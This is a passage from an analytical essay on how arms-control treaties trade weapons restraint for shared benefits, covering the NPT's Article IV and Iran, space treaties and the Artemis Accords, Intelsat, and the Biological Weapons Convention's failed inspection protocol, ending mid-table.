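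These refusals are weaker evidence than Sokolski suggests, because negotiators may reject a phrase they agree with if they think it unnecessary. The treaty also lets members export equipment for producing plutonium and enriched uranium under safeguards, which would be odd if its drafters thought that only the nuclear powers could own such equipment. Members' behaviour since 1970 supports the broad reading too. By Sokolski's own account, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Brazil, Iran and the United States have all held it.

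The narrow reading is stronger on two points. The first is that the promise of the "fullest possible" exchange obliges no state to supply any particular technology, as Christopher Ford, an American official, told the treaty's review conference in 2005. This follows easily from the wording, but it limits only what suppliers owe, so it doesn't affect a country that builds a plant alone. The second is that a state that breaks its safeguards obligations can't claim the full benefit of Article IV. In 2000 the treaty's members agreed that they should exercise the right in conformity with Article III as well as Articles I and II.

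Much then depends on whether inspectors can safeguard a fuel plant. Sokolski thinks they can't, and his main example is Japan's pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura. In 2003 Japanese officials admitted that they could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than forty crude bombs. The operators thought that 120 kilograms had gone into waste and that the rest might never have existed, because a reactor's plutonium output is only estimated. Probably nobody stole any plutonium, but an accounting system that can't distinguish an error that large from a theft gives poor warning.

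### Attempts to take the concession back

India's nuclear explosion in 1974 helped turn Washington against plutonium, as did West German and French export deals. In 1975 West Germany agreed to provide Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology and up to eight reactors, and France was selling reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The United States and other exporters began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published guidelines that asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling sensitive plants.

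American pressure did more than the guidelines to stop the French sales. South Korea gave up its plant in 1976, before the guidelines existed, and France withdrew from the Pakistani contract in 1978. West Germany kept its agreement with Brazil but promised to sell no more reprocessing plants. Pakistan and Brazil found ways around the refusals. Pakistan had already turned to enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a Urenco contractor in the Netherlands. Brazil's navy secretly developed centrifuges when the German enrichment process disappointed, and the government announced in 1987 that the navy had succeeded.

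The United States also tried to set an example. In 1976 President Gerald Ford said that the country no longer regarded reprocessing as inevitable, and in 1977 President Jimmy Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required the government to renegotiate its agreements so that customers would need American consent before reprocessing fuel that the United States had supplied.

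Euratom, whose agreement gave the United States no such veto, agreed to negotiate but conceded nothing for years. Presidents waived the requirement every year until 1996, when a new agreement took effect that gave Euratom consent in advance. Japan, which had built its Tokai-mura plant despite American objections, won thirty years of advance consent in 1988. India accepted neither the inspections nor the veto and got fuel for its American-built reactors from France instead. The law had the most influence over states with no other supplier and little over allies, whose plants were the largest.

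Carter's other initiative was the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which brought together experts from more than sixty countries between 1977 and 1980. Carter hoped they would find a fuel cycle that gave electricity without bomb material. According to Lovins and colleagues, the experts found no technical solution to the plutonium problem, and found that using fuel once and storing it was not necessarily much safer than reprocessing it. These findings undermined the American case against reprocessing, as did a design by American engineers for a quick, crude reprocessing plant. Defenders of reprocessing argued that if any country could extract plutonium cheaply and secretly, there was little point in banning large inspected plants. The evaluation did support Washington's view that waste could be stored safely without reprocessing and that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors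 had little appeal, but it endorsed breeders.

Lovins and colleagues objected that this endorsement came from the evaluation's growth assumptions. It projected 850 to 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity outside the communist countries by 2000, and with so many reactors uranium would have become scarce. Governments then quoted the assumed growth as if the experts had discovered it. Since 1973, forecasts for 2000 had already fallen by a factor of five for the world and eight for the United States. Actual capacity outside the communist and formerly communist countries was about 300 gigawatts in 2000, so the objection was sound. But the three critics were campaigners against nuclear power, and they went too far in saying that its collapse was under way. World capacity more than doubled in the 1980s as utilities finished reactors they had ordered earlier.

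Developing countries responded to the new controls by asking for reliable supply. The IAEA set up a committee on this in 1980, but it broke up in 1987 without an agreement. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that states without fuel plants renounce them in return for guaranteed fuel. Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan and Argentina were among those that refused, according to Sokolski. Iran also refused. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and secured the right to reopen the terms if a neighbour got better ones.

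That clause helps to explain why the concession has lasted. If uranium had become scarce, a ban on fuel-making would have deprived states of a large share of nuclear power's civilian value, and the restriction cost r would have been high. Because uranium is cheap, most states lose almost no electricity under the same ban. Some still refuse it because a fuel plant also brings a bomb closer, which counts toward w, the value of the military option, and because they resent a rule that exempts Japan and Germany. Neither reason depends on the price of uranium. The failed forecast also helped limit the spread of fuel plants, since few countries had a commercial reason to build them, and only a handful of states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium today.

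### Iran's enrichment

Iran is the hardest case. It built an enrichment plant in secret, which its opponents exposed in 2002. In 2005 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and from 2006 the UN Security Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium. A 2015 agreement lifted those orders and capped its enrichment at 3.67 percent. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran enriched to as high as 60 percent.

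Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, nor into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared last year. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), an American–Iranian memorandum in June allowed sixty days to settle the nuclear programme and sanctions, but the talks made too little progress. On 1 December President Donald Trump said that the United States no longer sought an agreement.

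Iran takes the broad reading of Article IV. In Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), its mission in Vienna maintains that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument sets a 3 percent ceiling on enrichment. The mission is correct about the NPT. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had just proposed that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz and keep enrichment at the level the treaty allows, but the treaty doesn't specify a level.

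The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* reports that the United States has resisted any deal that lets Iran keep enriching uranium. In October, however, the US vice president spoke only of "meaningful" cuts. The case against Iran is that it forfeited the right to enrich by breaking its safeguards obligations, and that the Security Council's orders apply again. Britain, France and Germany restored those orders in September 2025 under a procedure from the 2015 agreement. The orders require a complete halt, so a limit on enrichment would not satisfy them. Iran, Russia and China deny that the restoration was valid. Whether Iran may legally enrich depends more on that dispute than on Article IV, because UN members must obey the Council's binding orders whatever another treaty permits.

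Enrichment has little civilian value for Iran, whose only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel. The bombing has probably made the military option look more valuable. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in December that the NPT had failed to protect the country, and its parliament is considering a bill to leave the treaty. Cheaper uranium would not change either government's position.

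### Fuel guarantees as insurance

Suppliers have also tried to make fuel plants unnecessary by guaranteeing fuel. The main result is the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium at Oskemen in Kazakhstan, a modest version of the store that Eisenhower had imagined. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million in 2006 if governments added $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan did so, and in 2019 the bank received 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor.

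A state can buy from the bank only if a political disruption has cut off its supply and it can't get fuel commercially or from another government. It must have safeguards on all its nuclear activities and no unresolved finding against it. It pays the market price in advance, and may not enrich the fuel further or reprocess it without the IAEA's consent. It doesn't have to give up its right to make fuel, because developing countries would not have accepted the bank on that condition. No state is known to have bought fuel from the bank.

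A guarantee like this is insurance, so its value depends on the risk. Suppose a reactor idle for a year costs its owner $350 million in replacement electricity, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that supply is cut off and no other seller replaces it. The guarantee is then worth about $350,000 a year. A more anxious government could keep a spare load of fuel. If the load costs $80 million and interest is 5 percent, keeping it costs $4 million a year, so the guarantee can't be worth much more than that. A government would not give up something it values for its security in return for either sum.

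The states most likely to lose their supply are those under suspicion, and the bank's rules exclude them. Sokolski notes that India, Iraq, North Korea and Iran all lost access to foreign fuel because of their conduct. He also thinks talk of supply guarantees does harm because it makes fuel sound scarce, which helps governments justify having their own fuel plants.

The market has become less dependable since he wrote. Russia has over 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and in 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers until 2028. Russia responded with export restrictions, and by 2025 the price of enrichment was about three times its level before the invasion of Ukraine. Utilities paid more, drew on their stocks and signed contracts with other suppliers. The bank did not help them because it insures against a political refusal to sell, not a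 high price.

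## Space treaties and the decision to settle resource sharing later

The NPT's drafters promised states reactors, fuel and peaceful nuclear explosions before anyone knew what these would be worth. The drafters of the space treaties mostly postponed deciding how to share benefits until the benefits existed, vaguely in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and more formally in the Moon Agreement of 1979. More than a hundred states have joined the Outer Space Treaty, but no country that has landed a spacecraft safely on the Moon has ratified the Moon Agreement.

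### A weapons ban with no benefit attached

Governments negotiate space law mainly in the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute, finds it remarkable that the committee got states to cooperate for mutual gain during the Cold War. The committee's main achievement was the Outer Space Treaty.

Article I of the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* requires states that explore or use space to do so "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". The article sets no payment or quantity and creates no institution to carry out this promise. Some lawyers think the promise requires only that a state's activities in space not harm others. In 1996 the UN General Assembly declared that states were free to decide every aspect of their cooperation in space, so the countries with rockets choose what to share. Article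 II forbids states to appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means".

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bars the parties from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. It also bars military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Conventional weapons in orbit remain legal, as do missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. The drafters did not link Article IV to Article I, which says that space should be used for the benefit of all countries, so no clause releases a country from the weapons ban if it has gained nothing from space. Such a country could withdraw under Article XVI with a year's notice and no reason given, but no state has ever done so. COPUOS's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities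 in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties at the start of 2025.

No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Soviet Union came closest with a missile, in service from 1969 to 1983, that could send a warhead most of the way round the Earth before bringing it down. The United States accepted that the missile did not break the Outer Space Treaty.

The lack of conditions probably helped, because the ban did not rest on a forecast that could fail. In the formula for staying in a treaty, s − w + (a − r)·b, the treaty-dependent benefit a and the restriction cost r were both close to zero, so only security counted, and it favoured the ban. A bomb in orbit is over its target only at certain times, and it costs more and is harder to maintain than a missile in a silo. In 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific had crippled several satellites, including Britain's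 first. Only two countries could have put a bomb in orbit in 1967, so the others gave up something they could not do. The treaty's record is therefore weak evidence that unconditional bans work for weapons that countries want.

The treaty may face a harder test. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied it, and in April vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed Article IV. If the Americans are right, the most likely reason for the weapon is that civilian satellites became far more useful than anyone had expected. Ukraine's army relies on a commercial network of thousands of small satellites. There are too many to shoot down one by one, but a nuclear explosion could disable a large number of them. The value of the military option, w, would then have risen along with civilian value, and a better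 sharing clause would not reduce it.

### What the Moon Agreement left open

In 1970, less than a year after the first Moon landing, Argentina proposed a treaty that would make the Moon the common heritage of mankind. The Soviet Union offered a draft in 1971 that did not deal with mining. COPUOS took until 1979 to agree on a text.

The *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* also covers the other bodies of the solar system, apart from the Earth. It adds a little to the weapons ban, by forbidding any use or threat of force on the Moon and by keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit around it. Its main innovations concern resources:

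- Article 6 lets scientific missions collect samples and use lunar minerals to support themselves.
- Article 11, paragraph 1, makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind.
- Paragraph 3 prevents any state, organisation, company or person from owning the surface, the subsurface or natural resources "in place".
- Paragraph 5 commits the parties to set up an international regime for mining when it is about to become feasible.
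- Paragraph 7 lists the regime's purposes. They include an equitable sharing of the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for the countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.
- Article 18 put a review on the General Assembly's agenda ten years after the agreement took effect. A majority of the parties can also call a review conference, which must consider how to set up the regime in the light of new technology.

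The drafters settled the principle of sharing but left the amounts, the institution and the date for later. They did not appoint anyone to decide when mining is about to become feasible. They also did not say plainly whether a company may mine before the regime exists, or what happens if the parties cannot agree on one. The words "in place" add to the uncertainty, because a lawyer can argue that a rock is no longer in place once somebody removes it.

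The Moon Agreement took effect in July 1984, after five states had ratified it. The General Assembly considered the agreement's review in 1994 and left the text unchanged because no one was about to begin mining.

### Space colonies and the campaign against ratification

Some people in the 1970s expected lunar mining soon. In 1974 the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill published a design for space colonies and gave 1988 as the earliest date for the first, which would house 10,000 people. The colonists would build with lunar material, because lifting a tonne off the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy of lifting it off the Earth. They would earn money by making solar power satellites, huge arrays of solar panels that would send energy to the ground as microwaves.

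The US government studied the power satellites for three years. Its reference design had 60 satellites, each as powerful as five large nuclear reactors and weighing at least 35,000 tonnes, compared with about 420 tonnes for the International Space Station. The material would be launched from Earth, so the plan depended on cheap launches. NASA had expected the space shuttle to fly up to 60 times a year, but it never flew more than nine times in a year. In 1981 the National Research Council, an American advisory body, estimated that the system would cost about $3 trillion and advised the government not to fund its development for at least a decade.

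By then the forecast had helped to defeat the Moon Agreement in Washington. O'Neill's admirers had founded the L5 Society, named after a point near the Moon's orbit where a colony might sit. In 1980 the society hired Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer who had worked on the American side of the law of the sea talks, to lobby against ratification. The society argued that the regime promised in the agreement would resemble the authority that diplomats were then designing for the deep seabed, in which developing countries would have had most of the votes. It also feared that no company would invest while the terms were unsettled, so the agreement would amount to a ban on mining.

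The chief American negotiator, NASA's general counsel Neil Hosenball, replied that the agreement imposed no moratorium and that miners could own what they extracted. This was a reasonable reading of the text, but the leaders of both parties on the Senate's foreign relations committee had already asked the State Department not to sign. Neither the Carter nor the Reagan administration signed the agreement, and neither did the Soviet Union.

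Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland defend the agreement in a conference paper (2010). They find that the criticism is almost entirely about the common heritage principle, consider most of it unjustified, and argue that legal rules are needed to attract investment to the Moon. They are right that investors like clear rules, but the agreement did not supply any. A company can plan for paying a fifth of its profits to an international body, but if the share might be anything from nothing to four fifths, it can't plan and has good reason to lobby its government to stay out of the agreement.

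### Why states agree more easily before they know who will gain

There is a good argument for agreeing early on how to divide the resources. Suppose that mining will be worth 100 and that ten of the world's 100 states will do all of it, but nobody knows which ten. Without sharing, each state has a one-in-ten chance of earning 10, so it expects 1. If the miners pay half their earnings into a common pool for all 100 states, each state still expects 1. It gets a certain 0.5 from the pool and has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 5 from mining. A cautious government would prefer sharing, because it would get something even if it never mined.

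Once the ten mining countries are known, each gets 10 without sharing and 5.5 with it, so they refuse to share. If states postpone the terms, they negotiate them after the countries that would have to pay know who they are.

In practice, the United States already knew it would probably be a miner. If its chance was nine in ten, its expected payoff was 9 without sharing and 5 with it, even in 1979. The Outer Space Treaty had already secured the weapons ban, so in the test for suppliers, g ≥ a·b, the United States' gain g from other states' restraint was close to zero. It could therefore expect any sharing to make it worse off. Developing countries gave up almost nothing by joining, but there would be nothing to share unless the future miners joined too.

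An early settlement can also go wrong, of course, as the seabed terms did.

### National laws and the Artemis Accords

Another optimistic forecast led to the first serious challenge to the decision to settle resource sharing later. Two American companies, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, announced in 2012 and 2013 that they would mine asteroids. In November 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to own, use and sell any space resources they extract, while disclaiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Luxembourg also invested some €12 million in Planetary Resources and lost it. Both mining companies ran short of money and were sold without having mined anything.

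The laws remain, although the forecast was wrong. Their defenders compare space to the high seas, which no country owns although fishermen own the fish they catch. Russia and other critics reply that a government that grants property rights in lunar minerals is appropriating them "by any other means", even if it says it claims no sovereignty. The treaty's text supports either reading, and no court has ruled on the question.

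The Artemis Accords spread the American reading without a new treaty. The United States and seven other countries signed these non-binding principles, named after NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, in October 2020. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* quotes the key clause, in which signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation".

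Membership of the Artemis Accords has grown quickly, from 60 signatories in January 2026 (*Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal*, 2026) to 76 in late September (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*). Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). A country can sign without having a space programme or accepting any legal duty. Signing may also bring an invitation to help develop NASA's planned Moon base. A former NASA official who helped to write the Accords, quoted in *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026), praised the agency for inviting every signatory to take part. Signatories have no right to this access, which depends on American goodwill. China and Russia, which plan a lunar station of their own, have not signed.

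The Moon Agreement has meanwhile shrunk to 17 parties, according to the UN's record of the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. Saudi Arabia, the only state to have withdrawn, gave notice in January 2023 and left a year later. Astralytical notes that it gave no reason. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, thought the move unsurprising, given the country's plans for its space industry and its membership of the Artemis Accords. NASA (2026) announced on 31 August that Türkiye, a party to the agreement since 2012, had signed the Accords. At least nine other parties had already done so, among them Australia, the Netherlands and Mexico. The two commitments are not necessarily incompatible, since a state can believe in a future sharing regime while accepting that companies may mine before it exists. But each new signature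 to the Accords makes it harder for that regime to start from any other rule.

### Negotiations at the United Nations

Even if everyone agreed that mining was about to become feasible, only 17 states would be obliged to negotiate a regime. A 2019 paper for COPUOS made this point when 18 states were bound, and noted that the committee's other members had only the general principles of the Outer Space Treaty to guide them.

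COPUOS therefore set up a working group in 2021, open to all its members. According to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* by UNOOSA (the UN office that supports the committee), the group has until 2027 to recommend a set of principles, which the General Assembly may then adopt. The group's chair is Steven Freeland, one of the three lawyers who defended the Moon Agreement in 2010.

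COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) repeated the 1967 treaty's language about benefits for all countries. Ownership has been harder to settle. *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), from the observer group Space Renaissance International, comments on four proposed principles that had not yet achieved a "common understanding". One repeats the clause from the Artemis Accords almost word for word, with disputed qualifications in square brackets.

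At the April 2026 session, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Outer Space*, Freeland reported that the group would go through the draft in order, from the preamble to the definitions and the principles, and would aim for consensus by 2027. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar 2026) describes the meeting of 24 September as the first of six planned before the next session. Under the consensus rule, a single member can block the text. At the April session, the United States said that the existing law works and that members need no further binding agreements.

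Sharing is likely to wait again, because the working group's mandate lists it among possible areas for further work, after the principles. Even old opponents now take part in the discussion. The National Space Society, which published *Benefit Sharing of Space Development and Space Resource Exploitation* (2025), grew out of a merger between one such opponent, the L5 Society, and another group. O’Brien (2021), in *Exclusion or Sharing?*, proposes going back to the Moon Agreement, with a separate agreement to carry out its Article 11. He argues that the 1967 ban on appropriation already makes space a common resource.

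Mining is still some way off. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies for a total of $25,001, mainly to establish that such sales are legal. Two landers carrying equipment for these contracts reached the Moon in 2025, but one toppled over and the other crashed.

### The benefits that came from orbit

While diplomats argued about minerals, satellites became valuable for carrying television and telephone calls, showing people where they are, and photographing crops, forests and storms. The 1967 negotiators knew about satellite communications, but probably few imagined that farmers and taxi drivers would one day navigate by satellite.

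Navigation is the clearest example of a benefit that spread without a bargain. The US military built the Global Positioning System for its own use. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, President Reagan promised the world free use of the system's civilian signal. An extra user costs the owner nothing, so the supplier's test is easy to pass. But users have to trust the owner, and the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. Russia, China and the European Union all built their own systems, partly to avoid relying on a service that another country could switch off.

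Satellite images took longer to become free. The United States once charged more than $4,000 for a single scene from its Landsat satellites, and sold about 25,000 scenes in its best year. After it abolished the charge in 2008, users downloaded over a million in a year. Hardly any of this benefit depends on a treaty, because anyone with an internet connection can download the images.

Orbit did have one scarce resource. A satellite 35,800 kilometres above the equator keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so stays over the same spot, but only a limited number can fit there before their radio signals interfere. In 1976 eight equatorial countries claimed to own the stretches of this orbit above them, and other governments rejected the claim. In the 1980s, however, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, reserved a position and some frequencies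 for every country, whether or not it had a satellite. This gave developing countries an entitlement that neither space treaty had given them.

### Intelsat

The most successful attempt to share the benefits of space was the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), a business that carried telephone calls by satellite. In 1961 the UN General Assembly had called for satellite communications to be available to all countries without discrimination. Eleven governments founded Intelsat in 1964, on American initiative. Its first satellite, launched in 1965, could carry 240 telephone calls at once. By July 1969 its satellites covered the whole inhabited world, in time to carry pictures of the first Moon landing.

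Intelsat ran as a cooperative. Each member, usually through its national telephone company, owned a share of the satellites and paid that share of the costs. The organisation regularly adjusted the shares to match each member's use of the system, and paid its owners a return on their capital. Every user paid the same charge for a given type of service, so busy routes such as the Atlantic helped to pay for quiet ones between small countries. A country had only to build a ground station to join the network, and states outside the organisation could also buy capacity.

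Members didn't have to forecast the value of satellites correctly, because their shares followed actual use. As traffic grew and satellites got bigger, the annual charge for one end of a telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to less than $5,000 by the early 1980s.

It was in the suppliers' own interest to keep sharing. A telephone link is useful only if there is someone at the other end, so each new member made the system more useful to the United States. As the technology improved, both the U.S. gain g and what the country had to share increased. The United States also wanted a single global network in place before the Soviet Union could build a rival. Intelsat required no one to give up a weapon, so it is evidence about sharing but provides little evidence about arms control.

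Intelsat required some commercial restraint from its members, who had to consult it before setting up competing international systems. The United States enforced this firmly. When France and West Germany built a communications satellite, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. They accepted, and the satellite went up in 1974. European countries went on to develop their own rocket, Ariane. European members also resented the American company Comsat, which managed the system and at first owned 61 percent of it. A permanent agreement, in force from 1973, tied voting power more closely to use of the system and moved management to an international staff.

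Cheaper alternatives then undermined the Intelsat cooperative. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private international satellites were in the American national interest, and the first, owned by PanAmSat, was launched in 1988. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened the same year and could carry about 40,000 calls at once. Competitors targeted the busy routes, where Intelsat could not easily cut its prices without raising them for the small countries that depended on it.

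By the 1990s the United States, which had founded the system, was pressing to privatise it. In 2001 the members transferred the satellites to a private company, which private investors bought in 2005. The company went bankrupt in 2020, recovered, and became part of the Luxembourg operator SES in 2025. A small intergovernmental body remains to make sure the company keeps serving the countries that depend on it. COPUOS counted 149 parties to the body's founding agreement in 2025, 33 more than the Outer Space Treaty had.

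## The biological weapons ban and the unforeseen growth of biotechnology

Biotechnology became worth far more than the governments that banned biological weapons could have expected. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. In November 1973 a Californian team led by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer reported that it had cut and joined pieces of DNA and got bacteria to copy the result. By 1982 diabetics were using human insulin made with this technique, called gene splicing, and in 2024 Keytruda, a cancer drug that depends on it, brought in more than $29 billion. About 190 states belong to the convention and none has withdrawn, but the industry's growth has made the convention much harder to strengthen.

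### A ban on purposes

Article I of the BWC forbids states to make, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. The drafters used this test, which lawyers call a general-purpose criterion, instead of a list of banned germs. It covers any microbe made for a weapon, including kinds that nobody had imagined in 1972, so the members have never had to amend the article to deal with gene splicing. Successive review conferences have confirmed that the article covers such techniques.

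However, purpose is hard to inspect. A vaccine company may legally keep anthrax, while a weapons laboratory that keeps the same strain breaks the convention. The Soviet Union exploited this soon after signing by setting up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines but also ran much of a secret weapons programme. Scientists in the programme used gene splicing to make germs resistant to antibiotics. The convention had no inspectors, and as Wasil and colleagues note, it took defectors to expose the programme.

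The promise of peaceful exchange in Article X was something of an afterthought. *BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a draft that the Soviet Union's allies submitted in 1971, two years into the negotiations, and largely copied from the NPT. Non-aligned countries added a duty to cooperate in developing and applying biological discoveries, and nobody seems to have objected much. The promise must have seemed easy to keep, because the peaceful uses of microbes were mostly vaccines, antibiotics and brewing, and scientists published much of what they knew. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return.

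### More to protect and more to withhold

A fermenter that grows bacteria for insulin can also grow anthrax. As the biotechnology industry expanded, more countries wanted such equipment, and exporters had more reason to worry about where it went. In 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly from imported ingredients, Australia brought together 15 countries to coordinate their export licences. In the early 1990s this Australia Group added germs, toxins and biological equipment to its lists. Iraq had again shown the need for controls, because its scientists had grown anthrax from strains that an American culture collection had legally shipped to Baghdad.

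The Australia Group has no treaty. Each member decides on its own licences, but if one refuses a sale, the others have agreed to consult it before making the same sale. The group's control lists now include fermenters that hold as little as 20 litres.

Importing countries saw the Australia Group's export controls as a breach of Article X. According to Shearer and colleagues, some of them regarded the controls as discriminatory, and in 1994 China and others called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between the convention's members. They also wanted a body that could rule on refused sales. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela still argue that American sanctions violate the article by keeping out medical supplies. The exporting countries answer that they do not limit legitimate trade. Neither claim is easy to check, because the Australia Group keeps its members' refusals confidential.

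The dispute could have grown even if exporters had not become stricter. Few people notice if exporters hold back 1 percent of a small trade, but the same 1 percent is a serious loss once the trade is a hundred times larger. A country's view also depends on what it sells. India criticised the Australia Group for years, then joined it in 2018, when it was one of the world's main vaccine exporters.

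The convention supports both camps. Exporters cite Article III, which forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and importers cite Article X, which promises exchange for peaceful purposes. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the compromise that review conferences have repeatedly reached, which is that members should not use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers and that all of them should have effective export controls.

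Shearer and colleagues conducted 35 interviews with 48 diplomats and experts and found the same split over what the convention is for. Several delegations, mostly from developing countries, regarded development and capacity-building as a core part of it. One participant described a "grand bargain" in which states renounce the weapons in return for access to biology. Western delegations more often called the convention a disarmament treaty, and one expert thought Article X was meant only to stop the ban from hindering legitimate work. The history supports the Western view, since few governments in 1971 cared much about the article. But members undertook to "facilitate" exchange, which is more than promising not to hinder it.

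Members ask for different kinds of help than they offer. A database for matching the two held 76 requests and 30 offers. The requests were mostly for equipment, materials and training, while the offers had more to do with writing national laws and preventing the spread of weapons. Help can also lead to disputes between members. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the convention through Ukrainian public health laboratories that had received American support. Several governments replied that such support was exactly the kind of cooperation Article X calls for.

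### The inspection protocol of 2001

When the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light in the early 1990s, governments decided to add inspections to the treaty. From 1995 a group open to all members negotiated a binding protocol, and by the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had circulated a complete draft. Under the draft, states would declare the laboratories and factories that mattered most, and a new organisation would visit a random selection of them and investigate suspected violations.

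On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft and that no rewording would make it acceptable. The United States mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. A weapons programme can hide in a small undeclared building, and its staff can sterilise the equipment before visitors arrive. The United States also feared that visits would expose its defences against biological attack and its companies' commercial secrets, and that other countries would use the protocol to attack the Australia Group.

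Commercial secrecy was a bigger worry in biotechnology than in most industries. A patent usually discloses a chemical's formula, so a competitor learns little from a sample. But a biotechnology company's main asset may be a living strain, which a competitor could grow from a few cells, or the exact conditions in which the strain thrives. The trade association of American drug companies opposed routine visits.

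Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, replied that nobody had expected it to guarantee detection, but that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. The draft let companies cover equipment and refuse access to sensitive areas, and British officials who had tested inspections at pharmaceutical plants in the 1990s had concluded that companies could protect their secrets. Critics of the American position added that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits and then complained that the visits were weak. That September, the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research, which made some critics suspect that the United States mainly wanted to avoid awkward declarations.

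The strongest argument against inspections was that they would fail to detect weapons work. Anthrax letters killed five Americans that autumn, and the FBI later traced the powder to a flask in an American army laboratory. No visiting inspector would have noticed such a small quantity. But this shows only that inspections would miss some programmes. Biopreparat had large factories and tens of thousands of employees, and random visits might well have hindered it.

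The other governments could have signed the protocol without the United States, but they chose not to, and the negotiations ended.

### Why the chemical industry accepted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, also defines banned weapons by their purpose and promises peaceful cooperation. But it has inspectors, and its 193 members have let them into ordinary factories. Chemical manufacturing was already one of the world's largest industries during the negotiations in the 1980s, so governments knew roughly what inspections might damage. They tested inspections in working plants, and company representatives helped write the rules.

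The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Companies that handle more than a set amount report it, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 500 staff, sends inspectors to check. Managers can shield equipment unrelated to the inspection. The US Senate still worried about secrets and insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis.

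Membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention also brought a commercial advantage. From 2000, members could no longer trade chemicals on its second list with countries outside the convention. American chemical companies estimated that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales, and they lobbied the Senate to ratify. American drug companies had no similar sales at risk when their government rejected the biological protocol in 2001. The protocol would have added inspections without opening new markets, since they could already sell everywhere.

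Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and making that much leaves records and residues. A biological programme can start from one vial and grow what it needs in days or weeks. So the chemical negotiators might have succeeded even if the chemical industry had been young, though probably with weaker inspections. Inspections have not prevented every violation. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and the other members suspended some of its rights.

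### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe offer a general explanation of why some technologies are harder to control than others. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast it can convert civilian equipment to military use. The harder this is, the more closely inspectors have to look. They also ask how widely a technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it is, the more unrelated secrets the inspectors will see. The two questions give four combinations, with a typical case of each:

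| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
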